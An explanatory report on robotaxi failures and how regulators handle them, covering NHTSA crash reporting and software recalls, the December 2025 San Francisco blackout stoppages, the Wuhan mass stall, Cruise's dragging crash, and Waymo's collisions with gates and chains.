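# Robotaxi failures and recalls: stopping in traffic, hitting barriers, entering construction zones and flooded roads

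## How do regulators learn of robotaxi failures, and what does it mean to recall software?

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates on public roads with no human driver in the car. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its fleet had reached 4,488 cars by November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In September 2025, it was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California alone, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run smaller services. General Motors' Cruise was a serious competitor until it lost its California permits over an accident in 2023.

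Robotaxis have ordinary crashes, but much of the trouble they cause is more unusual. They stop in traffic lanes, hit gates and chains, enter closed construction zones and flooded roads, and pass school buses that have stopped for children. Most of the public's detailed knowledge of these failures comes from filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The filings are easy to misread because recall law was developed for physical parts, such as wheels and carburetors, and is now applied to software.

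### How a robotaxi drives

The hardware and software that do the driving make up the automated driving system, or ADS. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and the software compares the result with a detailed map the company made beforehand. The software identifies objects, such as a cyclist, a cone or a parked truck, and predicts where the moving ones will go in the next few seconds. It then plans a path, and steers and brakes to follow it. This cycle repeats many times a second.

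Errors at different points in that cycle can look the same to a bystander. A car that runs into a chain across a driveway may have missed the chain or detected it and responded badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a filing about collisions with gates and chains, includes both explanations.

Each robotaxi has a scope of operation (engineers say "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times in which its operator lets it drive. Robotaxis are Level 4 automation, in which the system does all the driving within set limits and needs no person ready to take over, whereas Level 5 has no limits. The scope matters for recalls because shrinking it is the quickest remedy available. For example, a company whose cars have problems on freeways can take them off freeways the same day.

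When the system cannot continue, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, although a stopped car can still be dangerous if it blocks a fire engine. The system can also request remote assistance from staff who respond to its queries or suggest a path without steering the car continuously. Federal investigators reported that a remote-assistance error allowed a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus in Austin, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

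### How a failure reaches the regulator

The main formal channel is an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, the companies on an attached list must report crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. How fast they must report depends on the severity:

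| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment; a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user; an air bag deployed; or a vehicle needed towing | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| None of these, but the company expects property damage above $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |

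A crash is reported when a robotaxi dents a parking gate at walking speed, but usually not when a careless human driver lightly bumps a robotaxi from behind.

The reporting rules define "notice" and involvement broadly. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. A robotaxi also counts as involved if its driving allegedly contributed to a collision between others, even if it touched nothing. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

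NHTSA left the thresholds unchanged when it reviewed the order in 2026. In the notice announcing this decision, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it described the order as an early-warning mechanism and declined to add fleet mileage to it. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, by the California State Assembly's count, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

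For the odder failures, the bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes. It does not require an operator to report to NHTSA when a robotaxi blocks a lane for an hour, passes a school bus that has its lights flashing, or drives between the cones of a closed lane, unless a collision follows. The agency considered wider reporting in the same 2026 review but objected that near-miss reports would add to the companies' burden. For incidents without a crash, it relies on other sources, including consumer complaints, police reports and the press.

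The school bus investigation began with media reports, according to its opening summary, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), dated October 17, 2025. Five weeks later, agency official Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about a letter in which Austin's school district had cited 19 incidents. Topka asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Ordinary complaints can also lead to an investigation, though no set number triggers one. The person complaining need not own the vehicle, so the public can report robotaxis owned only by the company. In California, police officers can now also issue a notice when a robotaxi commits a traffic violation, and the company passes it on to the state.

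The company often learns of a failure first because its cars record their own driving. Waymo also has internal bodies that review incidents and can restrict the fleet. One of them, the Field Safety Committee, began looking at construction-zone entries in Phoenix on April 20, 2026, a day after five of the six entries had happened. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the mandatory report on the fifth day (NHTSA, 2026).

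Relying on companies to report failures works only if they are candid. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

### From a suspicion to a recall

Before opening a formal investigation, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation ranks a suspected fault by how often it occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. In a sample grid from NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a fault that a typical driver or occupant would notice ranks lower than one that gives no warning. The lower ranking makes sense for squealing brakes, but nobody is at the wheel of a robotaxi to act on a warning, so it's hard to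 see how it could apply to most driving errors.

The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA aims to complete one within eight months, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Its main instrument is the information request, a letter that the company must answer on pain of the same daily fines. The one in the school bus case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), contains twelve numbered requests, and some of them go deep into the machine. NHTSA asked for:

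- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the denominator that crash reports lack
- video of each incident, alongside the path the system had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users
- the criteria by which the software or the remote staff decide that a car may proceed past a bus
- every relevant change to the system since March 2020, and any that might follow within 120 days.

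If the answers don't settle the matter, the office can move to an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish in 18 months. It may run its own tests or send questions to other manufacturers for comparison. When the evidence points to a defect and the company still has not acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. After that it can make a formal finding and order one, and the Justice Department can go to court. Cases usually end well before this, because the manufacturer files a recall while it is still in talks with the agency. Many recalls never involve a formal investigation. In 2019 the agency counted 966 recalls and 88 investigations.

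If a recall's repair seems inadequate, NHTSA can investigate it. This investigation, called a recall query, also has an eight-month target.

The law requires a defect and an unreasonable risk to safety arising from it. NHTSA (2016) explained how it interprets both requirements in a bulletin on automated vehicles, where it also took the position that software is motor vehicle equipment. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a "significant number of failures" in normal use is enough to establish a defect, even if nobody has found the engineering cause, and that "significant" means little more than not trivial. When engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA holds that a defect exists even if the software has not yet failed.

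Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the harm expected in the future, so a risk can be unreasonable before anyone has been hurt. Normally the agency must expect a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths, but the threshold is much lower for grave hazards. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could cause engine fires, the court thought even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many.

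The test does not account for crashes avoided elsewhere. Courts have compared failure rates with those of similar parts and similar vehicles, but a robotaxi could hit people far less often than human drivers do and still be subject to recall for driving into floodwater. Waymo appears to have raised this with NHTSA, since it mentioned discussions with the agency about "comparative risk" in its gates-and-chains filing. Waymo also said there that it was recalling the cars to "fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", which suggests it may not have considered them unsafe.

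NHTSA has authority over vehicle defects, but states grant permission to carry passengers without a driver. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit or restrict where the cars go. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, and within days the company filed two federal recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

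### What happens when the recalled part is the driver

The manufacturer of an ordinary car must send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the regulation, within five working days of when it knew or should have known of a safety defect. The report describes the defect, how the company found it, how many vehicles it affects, the danger and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must then send letters to owners within 60 days. Getting owners to bring their cars in is slow, and the manufacturer reports to NHTSA on how many have done so.

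Waymo files the same form but skips most of the other recall steps, because it owns every car and updates the software remotely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, has "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the spaces for notification dates. NHTSA has not updated its form letters to reflect this. Its reply to the flooding recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter to owners.

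The repair may also come before the recall. Waymo finished installing its new software for gates and chains on December 26, 2024, but didn't decide on the recall until May 1, 2025. The recall covered 1,212 robotaxis but didn't take them off the road, since all of them had been running the new software for more than four months. Waymo also filed its December 2025 school bus recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after updating the software.

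In other cases the company files before a real repair exists. In the flooded-road recall, the cars had received only an interim remedy, tighter weather limits and revised maps, while the company worked on the software. Of the two problems recalled in November 2026, Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one before filing and had responded to the other only by no longer driving on freeways. All of these are called recalls, and only the remedy section of the form distinguishes them.

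A recall filing also includes the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. For construction zones, Waymo entered 100% of 3,871 cars, while the chronology in the same filing lists 13 entries into closed zones (and alludes to others), or about one for every 300 cars. These figures are consistent because the percentage measures how many cars have the defect, not how many have failed. A bad batch of brake hoses affects only the cars fitted with them, but Waymo's cars all run the same driving software. Any of the 3,871 would probably have made the same mistake at the same ramp on the same night, so all of them have the defect, including those that never went near a construction zone.

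The number of cars in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet. Waymo's first recall over gates covered 1,212 vehicles. Its school bus recall covered 3,067, according to the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents), and its November 2026 recalls covered all 4,488. A company with ten cars and a much worse system would recall only ten. Pony.ai once recalled three, after a test car's driving system shut down and the car hit a street sign.

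Some in the industry have doubted that the recall rules apply to prototype equipment that its own maker is operating as part of testing, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) described the debate as continuing. It is fairly clear that NHTSA thinks the rules do apply, because its current reporting order counts prototype systems and their software as motor vehicle equipment.

A large advantage of shared software is that a good repair reaches every car. Waymo updated all its driverless cars for construction zones between June 16 and June 29, 2026. But shared software also makes the usual measure of a successful recall, the percentage of vehicles repaired, nearly useless. That percentage reached 100% by the end of June, and in the autumn Waymo's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again.

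## Why do robotaxis stop in traffic lanes, and whom does it endanger?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program robotaxis to stop and request remote assistance when the software can't determine what to do. Stopping prevents a car whose software has misread the scene from hitting and killing someone, a danger that increases with speed, since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. Engineers also don't have to foresee the particular problem, because the car can respond the same way to a fallen tree, a failed sensor or a traffic light that has gone dark.

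How safe a stop is depends on where the car ends up. A robotaxi at the curb with its hazard lights flashing has plainly reached a minimal risk condition. One that pauses in a traffic lane until a remote worker responds is harder to classify. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. Smith has pushed for four years for the engineering standard that defines the levels to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

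Operators say their vehicles don't depend on getting an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if nobody responds to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck will do something safe such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied to the same inquiry that its cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. This fallback is narrower, and seems to leave out the case where the connection works but nobody is free to answer. Waymo cars had this problem during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

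### Braking and the traffic behind

A car that stops abruptly is most dangerous to whoever is following it. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise over cars that braked too hard or became immobile in the road. NHTSA's closing summary, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), reports 7,632 hard-braking events. Investigators selected these events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the car had good reason to brake, so the total may include justified braking. They concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes.

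Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covered 1,194 cars, explains what could make them brake. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle or cyclist approaching close behind, or the sensors could lose precision because the follower was so near. The software could also react to a supposed risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower. Braking because someone is close behind makes a collision more likely.

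Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related, two fewer than NHTSA, and disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It had presented data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Cruise had changed the software by the time it filed the recall anyway in August 2024, after NHTSA asked for one to close the investigation.

Zoox went through nearly the same process. On April 24, 2024, one of its test cars in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached fast and crossed behind another Zoox car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, which helped cause a crash. Both cars had safety drivers. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that Zoox vehicles had contributed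 to four collisions, and the agency closed the case with a recall of 258 vehicles. Zoox had argued that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were unlikely and the harm would be minor. It recalled the software in March 2025, four months after finishing the repair.

These numbers are small, and both companies made a fair point about frequency, but all seven crashes that hurt someone in the two investigations involved a vulnerable road user. A motorcyclist who hits the back of a robotaxi doesn't have the crumple zone and air bag that protect a driver.

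### Cars that stay where they stop

Cruise's immobile cars did not lead to a recall, and the recall that closed NHTSA's investigation dealt only with braking. NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators, and none of the stalls it reviewed had resulted in a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how easily other drivers could see it with its hazard lights on.

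That conclusion was reasonable for an agency that measures danger mainly by crashes, but it leaves out patients whose ambulances are stuck behind stalled robotaxis, because crash reports don't include them.

A robotaxi trying to stay out of one group's way can also end up blocking another. On August 26, 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Over the next three months or so, the company found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection, none of which led to a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which covered 332 vehicles, lists several causes, including mislabeled double-parked vehicles and "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". A company spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database,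 that a robotaxi trying not to block an intersection at a red light might stop in the crosswalk instead.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes first asks remote staff to confirm that the car may proceed. Waymo introduced this check out of caution in its early days, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them.

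The fullest figures come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

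Staff had to retrieve the others by hand. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 such cases. There were only 829 cars, so the authority was mistaken when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled; that figure is the number of stops. Waymo added that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

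San Francisco's transport agency replied two weeks later on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Put together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars have few problems for several hours |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, and has to move it so that other units can get in |
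| 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 | Confirmation requests begin to rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | Firefighters go to a working fire off Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks an additional unit |
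| 5:53 | A dispatcher trying to get that car removed is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of problem cars to the city reach their peak |

Waymo attributes the stoppages to the surge in requests, but the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge. The peak in reports also came after the company had suspended service, which stops new rides but doesn't remove cars already standing in intersections.

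Waymo's emergency hotline was also backed up. City dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. This took up dispatchers' time when the city was receiving about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Waymo had some warning that the hotline could fail. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers had called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

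The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks these are undercounts because its employees had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. The city also conceded that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, and it did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

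Moving a stalled robotaxi takes a fire crew's time even when everything works. A firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals, then tries to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the remote staff can't reposition the car, they can release the controls so the firefighter can drive it away.

Waymo was slow to provide numbers. At a conference before the commission on January 9, its representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had blocked first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed its stoppage data was confidential, then released the totals three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

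### How a rare request becomes a queue

Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many agents were on duty. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo told Markey that the average request gets an answer within seconds, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

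A few people can look after many cars because requests for help are infrequent and arrive independently of one another. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when many requests arrive together.

Suppose 800 cars share ten agents, and each answer takes half a minute. The agents can then handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every two hours, so about seven arrive per minute and the agents are idle two-thirds of the time. If the requests are independent (so that the number per minute follows a Poisson distribution), more than 20 will arrive in the same minute by chance only about once every three months, and the agents will clear the excess almost immediately.

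Now suppose the lights go out, and each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. A passenger could still easily take a whole ride without one, but 40 requests now arrive per minute and the agents can answer only 20. At first the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, then more slowly, because waiting cars don't send new requests. After ten minutes, about 160 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait about eight minutes.

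The queue levels off when the arrivals fall to what the agents can handle. If a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and then waits W minutes for an answer, it sends one request every 20 + W minutes, and the balance is

800 / (20 + W) = 20

which gives W = 20. Each car then spends as much time standing as driving, so at any moment 400 of the 800 are standing in the road.

The agents have gone from mostly idle to overwhelmed, although the rate of requests rose only sixfold. Almost nothing goes wrong until the load passes a threshold. With 30 agents instead of ten, or with one request per car per hour, the queue would almost disappear. A company can therefore have excellent response times for years and learn very little about how it would do in a blackout. Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

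The real situation was probably worse than this sketch because some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, as Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may release a car that can't move because the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would explain.

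### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, a Waymo product director told the city hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This reduces the number of requests instead of adding agents to answer them, and it's likely to be the more effective fix because it works however large the fleet becomes. The company also said it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and had begun to sort operational problems by priority.

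The repair may have removed a protection during blackouts, since the confirmation checks might sometimes have stopped a car from entering a junction at the wrong moment. Outsiders can't judge how much protection the checks gave, because Waymo, citing trade secrets, refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often human input changes what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a later report from Markey's office, states that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

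The repair also only addresses dark traffic lights, and robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews for other reasons. In Texas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). New Texas regulations will require operators to have a license and an emergency response plan (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

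Federal regulators now take obstruction more seriously than they did when they closed the Cruise case. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies, as Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*. A week later, Zoox filed a recall of 105 robotaxis after an empty one drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped there. It backed out only with a remote worker's guidance, and nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) described the safety risk as a crash or impeding first responders. At least one operator has therefore treated obstruction as a safety defect even when no crash has occurred.

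### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

A large part of a robotaxi fleet appears to have failed at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan, whereas San Francisco's cars were mostly in working order and waiting for permission to go. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more and that police blamed a "system failure", though the cause was still under investigation.

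*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that some of the cars had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reported. Staying in a stationary car on a fast road is dangerous too. The police said there were no injuries. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, published by the Chinese news site Jiemian, reported that passengers had waited for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis.

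Each of those videos is weak evidence on its own, but together they are consistent with NHTSA's statement about Cruise that the danger of a stalled car depends on its location. Cruise's stalls may have been harmless partly because of where they happened. The Chinese government responded by suspending new permits for driverless cars across the industry and telling local authorities to step up their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

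### Why a car should not always clear the lane

Robotaxis caused problems by stopping in the road in San Francisco and Wuhan, but getting out of the road can also be dangerous. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured someone while pulling over.

In the crash that cost Cruise its California permit, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars. The car steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. If it had stayed there, people would probably remember the crash as mainly the other driver's fault. But Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact, the apparent severity and who else was involved. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled toward the edge of the road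 with the pedestrian underneath. It had failed to detect that anyone was there, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023).

Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered 950 units. Cruise also estimated that the fault might lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. At that mileage, a fleet with the same fault could have such a collision once every two and a half weeks to six months.

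Zoox later found a related weakness in its own cars. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, the software might not detect a person lying right next to the vehicle when it is moving at less than half a meter per second, roughly the speed at which a car starts to pull away.

So a car that has just hit a person, or may have, should stay still, and a car that is only waiting for advice should get out of the lane. Cruise already had roughly this rule, but its car misclassified the crash. A robotaxi has to classify a crash when its perception of the surroundings may be wrong. A remote worker could help by checking the camera images, if one responds.

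### Is stopping the safer error?

The operators' case for stopping is strongest when only one car stops. If the software has misjudged a situation, an unnecessary stop usually delays other people by a few minutes, but driving on when the car should have stopped can kill someone. The evidence so far broadly supports the operators. NHTSA found no crash or injury in the Cruise stalls it reviewed, and more than 96% of Waymo's stops in the blackout ended without anyone coming to retrieve the car. Sudden braking has injured a small number of people.

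Operators also have ways to limit the harm. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded, which helps limit the queue for assistance. Tesla lets remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, which avoids the wait for a crew. Waymo doesn't allow remote driving, but it has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

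Critics reply that many robotaxis can stop at once. Cars in a fleet share software and remote staff, and often a mobile network, so whatever stops one may stop hundreds, whereas one human driver stalling doesn't make the driver at the next intersection more likely to stall. The disruption also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Traffic can get around one stopped vehicle, but a few dozen can block the alternative routes, including the ones an ambulance would use. Koopman told Fortune that the San Francisco stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. If so, a fleet could fail even if each of its cars had passed every test individually.

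San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies rehearse them with the city. Waymo told the commission that it didn't believe the blackout had raised any safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. California has since adopted rules on how fast operators must respond to emergency officials and on keeping cars out of emergency zones. The city's argument is stronger. Waymo's repairs may well prevent a repeat of December 20, but the company devised them after that emergency and specifically for it.

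Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. A major earthquake could take down the mobile network along with the traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's cars would then have to find somewhere to pull over at once, without help, on streets the city needs for fire engines and evacuation.

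## Why have robotaxis driven into gates, chains, poles and towed vehicles?

In December 2022, a driverless Waymo car slowed for a barrier arm in a Phoenix parking lot, then carried on at 11 miles per hour and pushed the arm open. Waymo described the crash in a report to NHTSA, which the website Platform Aeronaut has copied as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2022). Over the next two years, Waymo's cars hit at least 15 more gates, chains and similar barriers.

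None of these collisions injured anyone, but attentive human drivers don't often hit closed gates. NHTSA and Waymo came to disagree over how much such mistakes matter.

### The investigation of Waymo

NHTSA began investigating Waymo on May 13, 2024, over 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Ten days later, the agency's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) added nine more incidents and asked Waymo to explain the decisions that had led to each one. Reports of 11 of the 31 incidents came from social media. One post showed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while it followed a tree that another vehicle was towing.

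Seven of the incidents were collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo told the agency about nine others, the last on December 11, 2024. In its recall filing, Waymo said it had already identified these collisions as a weakness and was working on the software when the investigation began.

In June 2024, NHTSA sent a longer list of questions, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). It defined "traffic control device" to include gates and chains that control traffic on private property robotaxis can reach. Under that definition, a car that pushes through such a chain has failed to obey a traffic control device as well as hit an object.

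Waymo didn't specify in its May 2025 recall filing which collisions came from poor detection and which from a poor response. It entered "NR", for "not reported", in the space for the cause of the defect, as it had in two earlier recalls over collisions. The individual crash reports are more helpful because they often describe what the car did just before impact.

### Missing a chain

A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin and has nothing underneath it. In a camera image, a chain 20 meters away may be a gray line only a pixel or two thick against gray asphalt. Radar detects metal well but locates it imprecisely, so the echo from a chain can blend into the echoes from nearby posts and parked cars. A rope or a plastic arm reflects very little radar. The car's map helps only if the chain was up when the company mapped the parking lot. NHTSA asked Waymo how it dealt with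 barriers that had moved since the area was mapped.

Lidar should do better, but it samples the scene in rows of laser pulses that spread apart with distance. Waymo's filing doesn't give the figures for its sensors, but suppose, for illustration, that neighboring rows are 0.2 degrees apart. At 20 meters, the gap between rows is about 7 centimeters. A chain that sags 20 centimeters in the middle crosses about three rows on each side of its lowest point, so the lidar may get six points in mid-air per scan. At 5 meters, the gap is less than 2 centimeters, and the lidar gets enough points to trace the chain's shape.

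A car traveling at 5 miles per hour takes almost seven seconds to cover those 15 meters, and it can stop in about one second. At parking-lot speeds, the sensors probably collect enough data in time. If the car still hits the chain, a likely explanation is that the software discarded the points. It has to discard some, because drizzle, exhaust and insects also produce scattered points in mid-air. A car that braked for all of them would cause the kind of rear-end collisions that led Cruise and Zoox to recall their software.

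Thin objects are more dangerous at higher speeds. In August 2024, a Waymo car in Atlanta with a test driver on board hit a fallen utility line at 23 miles per hour, according to a report copied by Platform Aeronaut. The line hung from a pole into the car's lane and wasn't live. At that speed, a car travels 15 meters in a second and a half and needs about 10 meters to stop, so the software can't wait until it detects the object clearly.

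### Detecting a gate and hitting it anyway

The Phoenix car of December 2022 slowed for the barrier arm, so it had presumably detected something there. The same goes for a car in Los Angeles in July 2025, which stopped for a closed arm at 4:11 a.m. and then drove into it at 2 miles per hour, according to another Waymo filing on Platform Aeronaut. Waymo didn't explain in either report why the car started forward again. The software may have reclassified the arm as something harmless or lost track of it, and better sensors wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

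Robotaxis have also hit moving gates. In October 2023, a Waymo car leaving the parking lot of Central High School in Phoenix hit a closing automatic gate at 19 miles per hour, according to Platform Aeronaut. Cars in Scottsdale and Los Angeles also hit closing gates early the next year. To avoid them, the software has to predict where the gate will be when the car reaches it, even though a gate stands still nearly all day. In a later case in Scottsdale, the car slowed and steered away from a closing gate, but the gate still hit one of its sensors.

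Barrier arms are also a problem for robotaxis that are second in line, because many arms rise for one vehicle and come down behind it. In December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles waited at a closed arm until another vehicle arrived and the arm went up. The Waymo car tried to follow it through, and the arm came down on its front, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo's software apparently treated the raised arm as an open road, whereas human drivers usually understand that they need their own ticket or access card. In June 2026, another Waymo car made much the same mistake behind an SUV in Scottsdale.

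### After the repair

The last collision in Waymo's filing happened on December 11, 2024, while the company was still installing the corrected software, a process it began on November 7. Waymo didn't specify which version the car was running, and the collision shows a failure of the repair only if the car had the new one. This may be the Los Angeles collision with the descending arm, but the public report of that collision omits the day.

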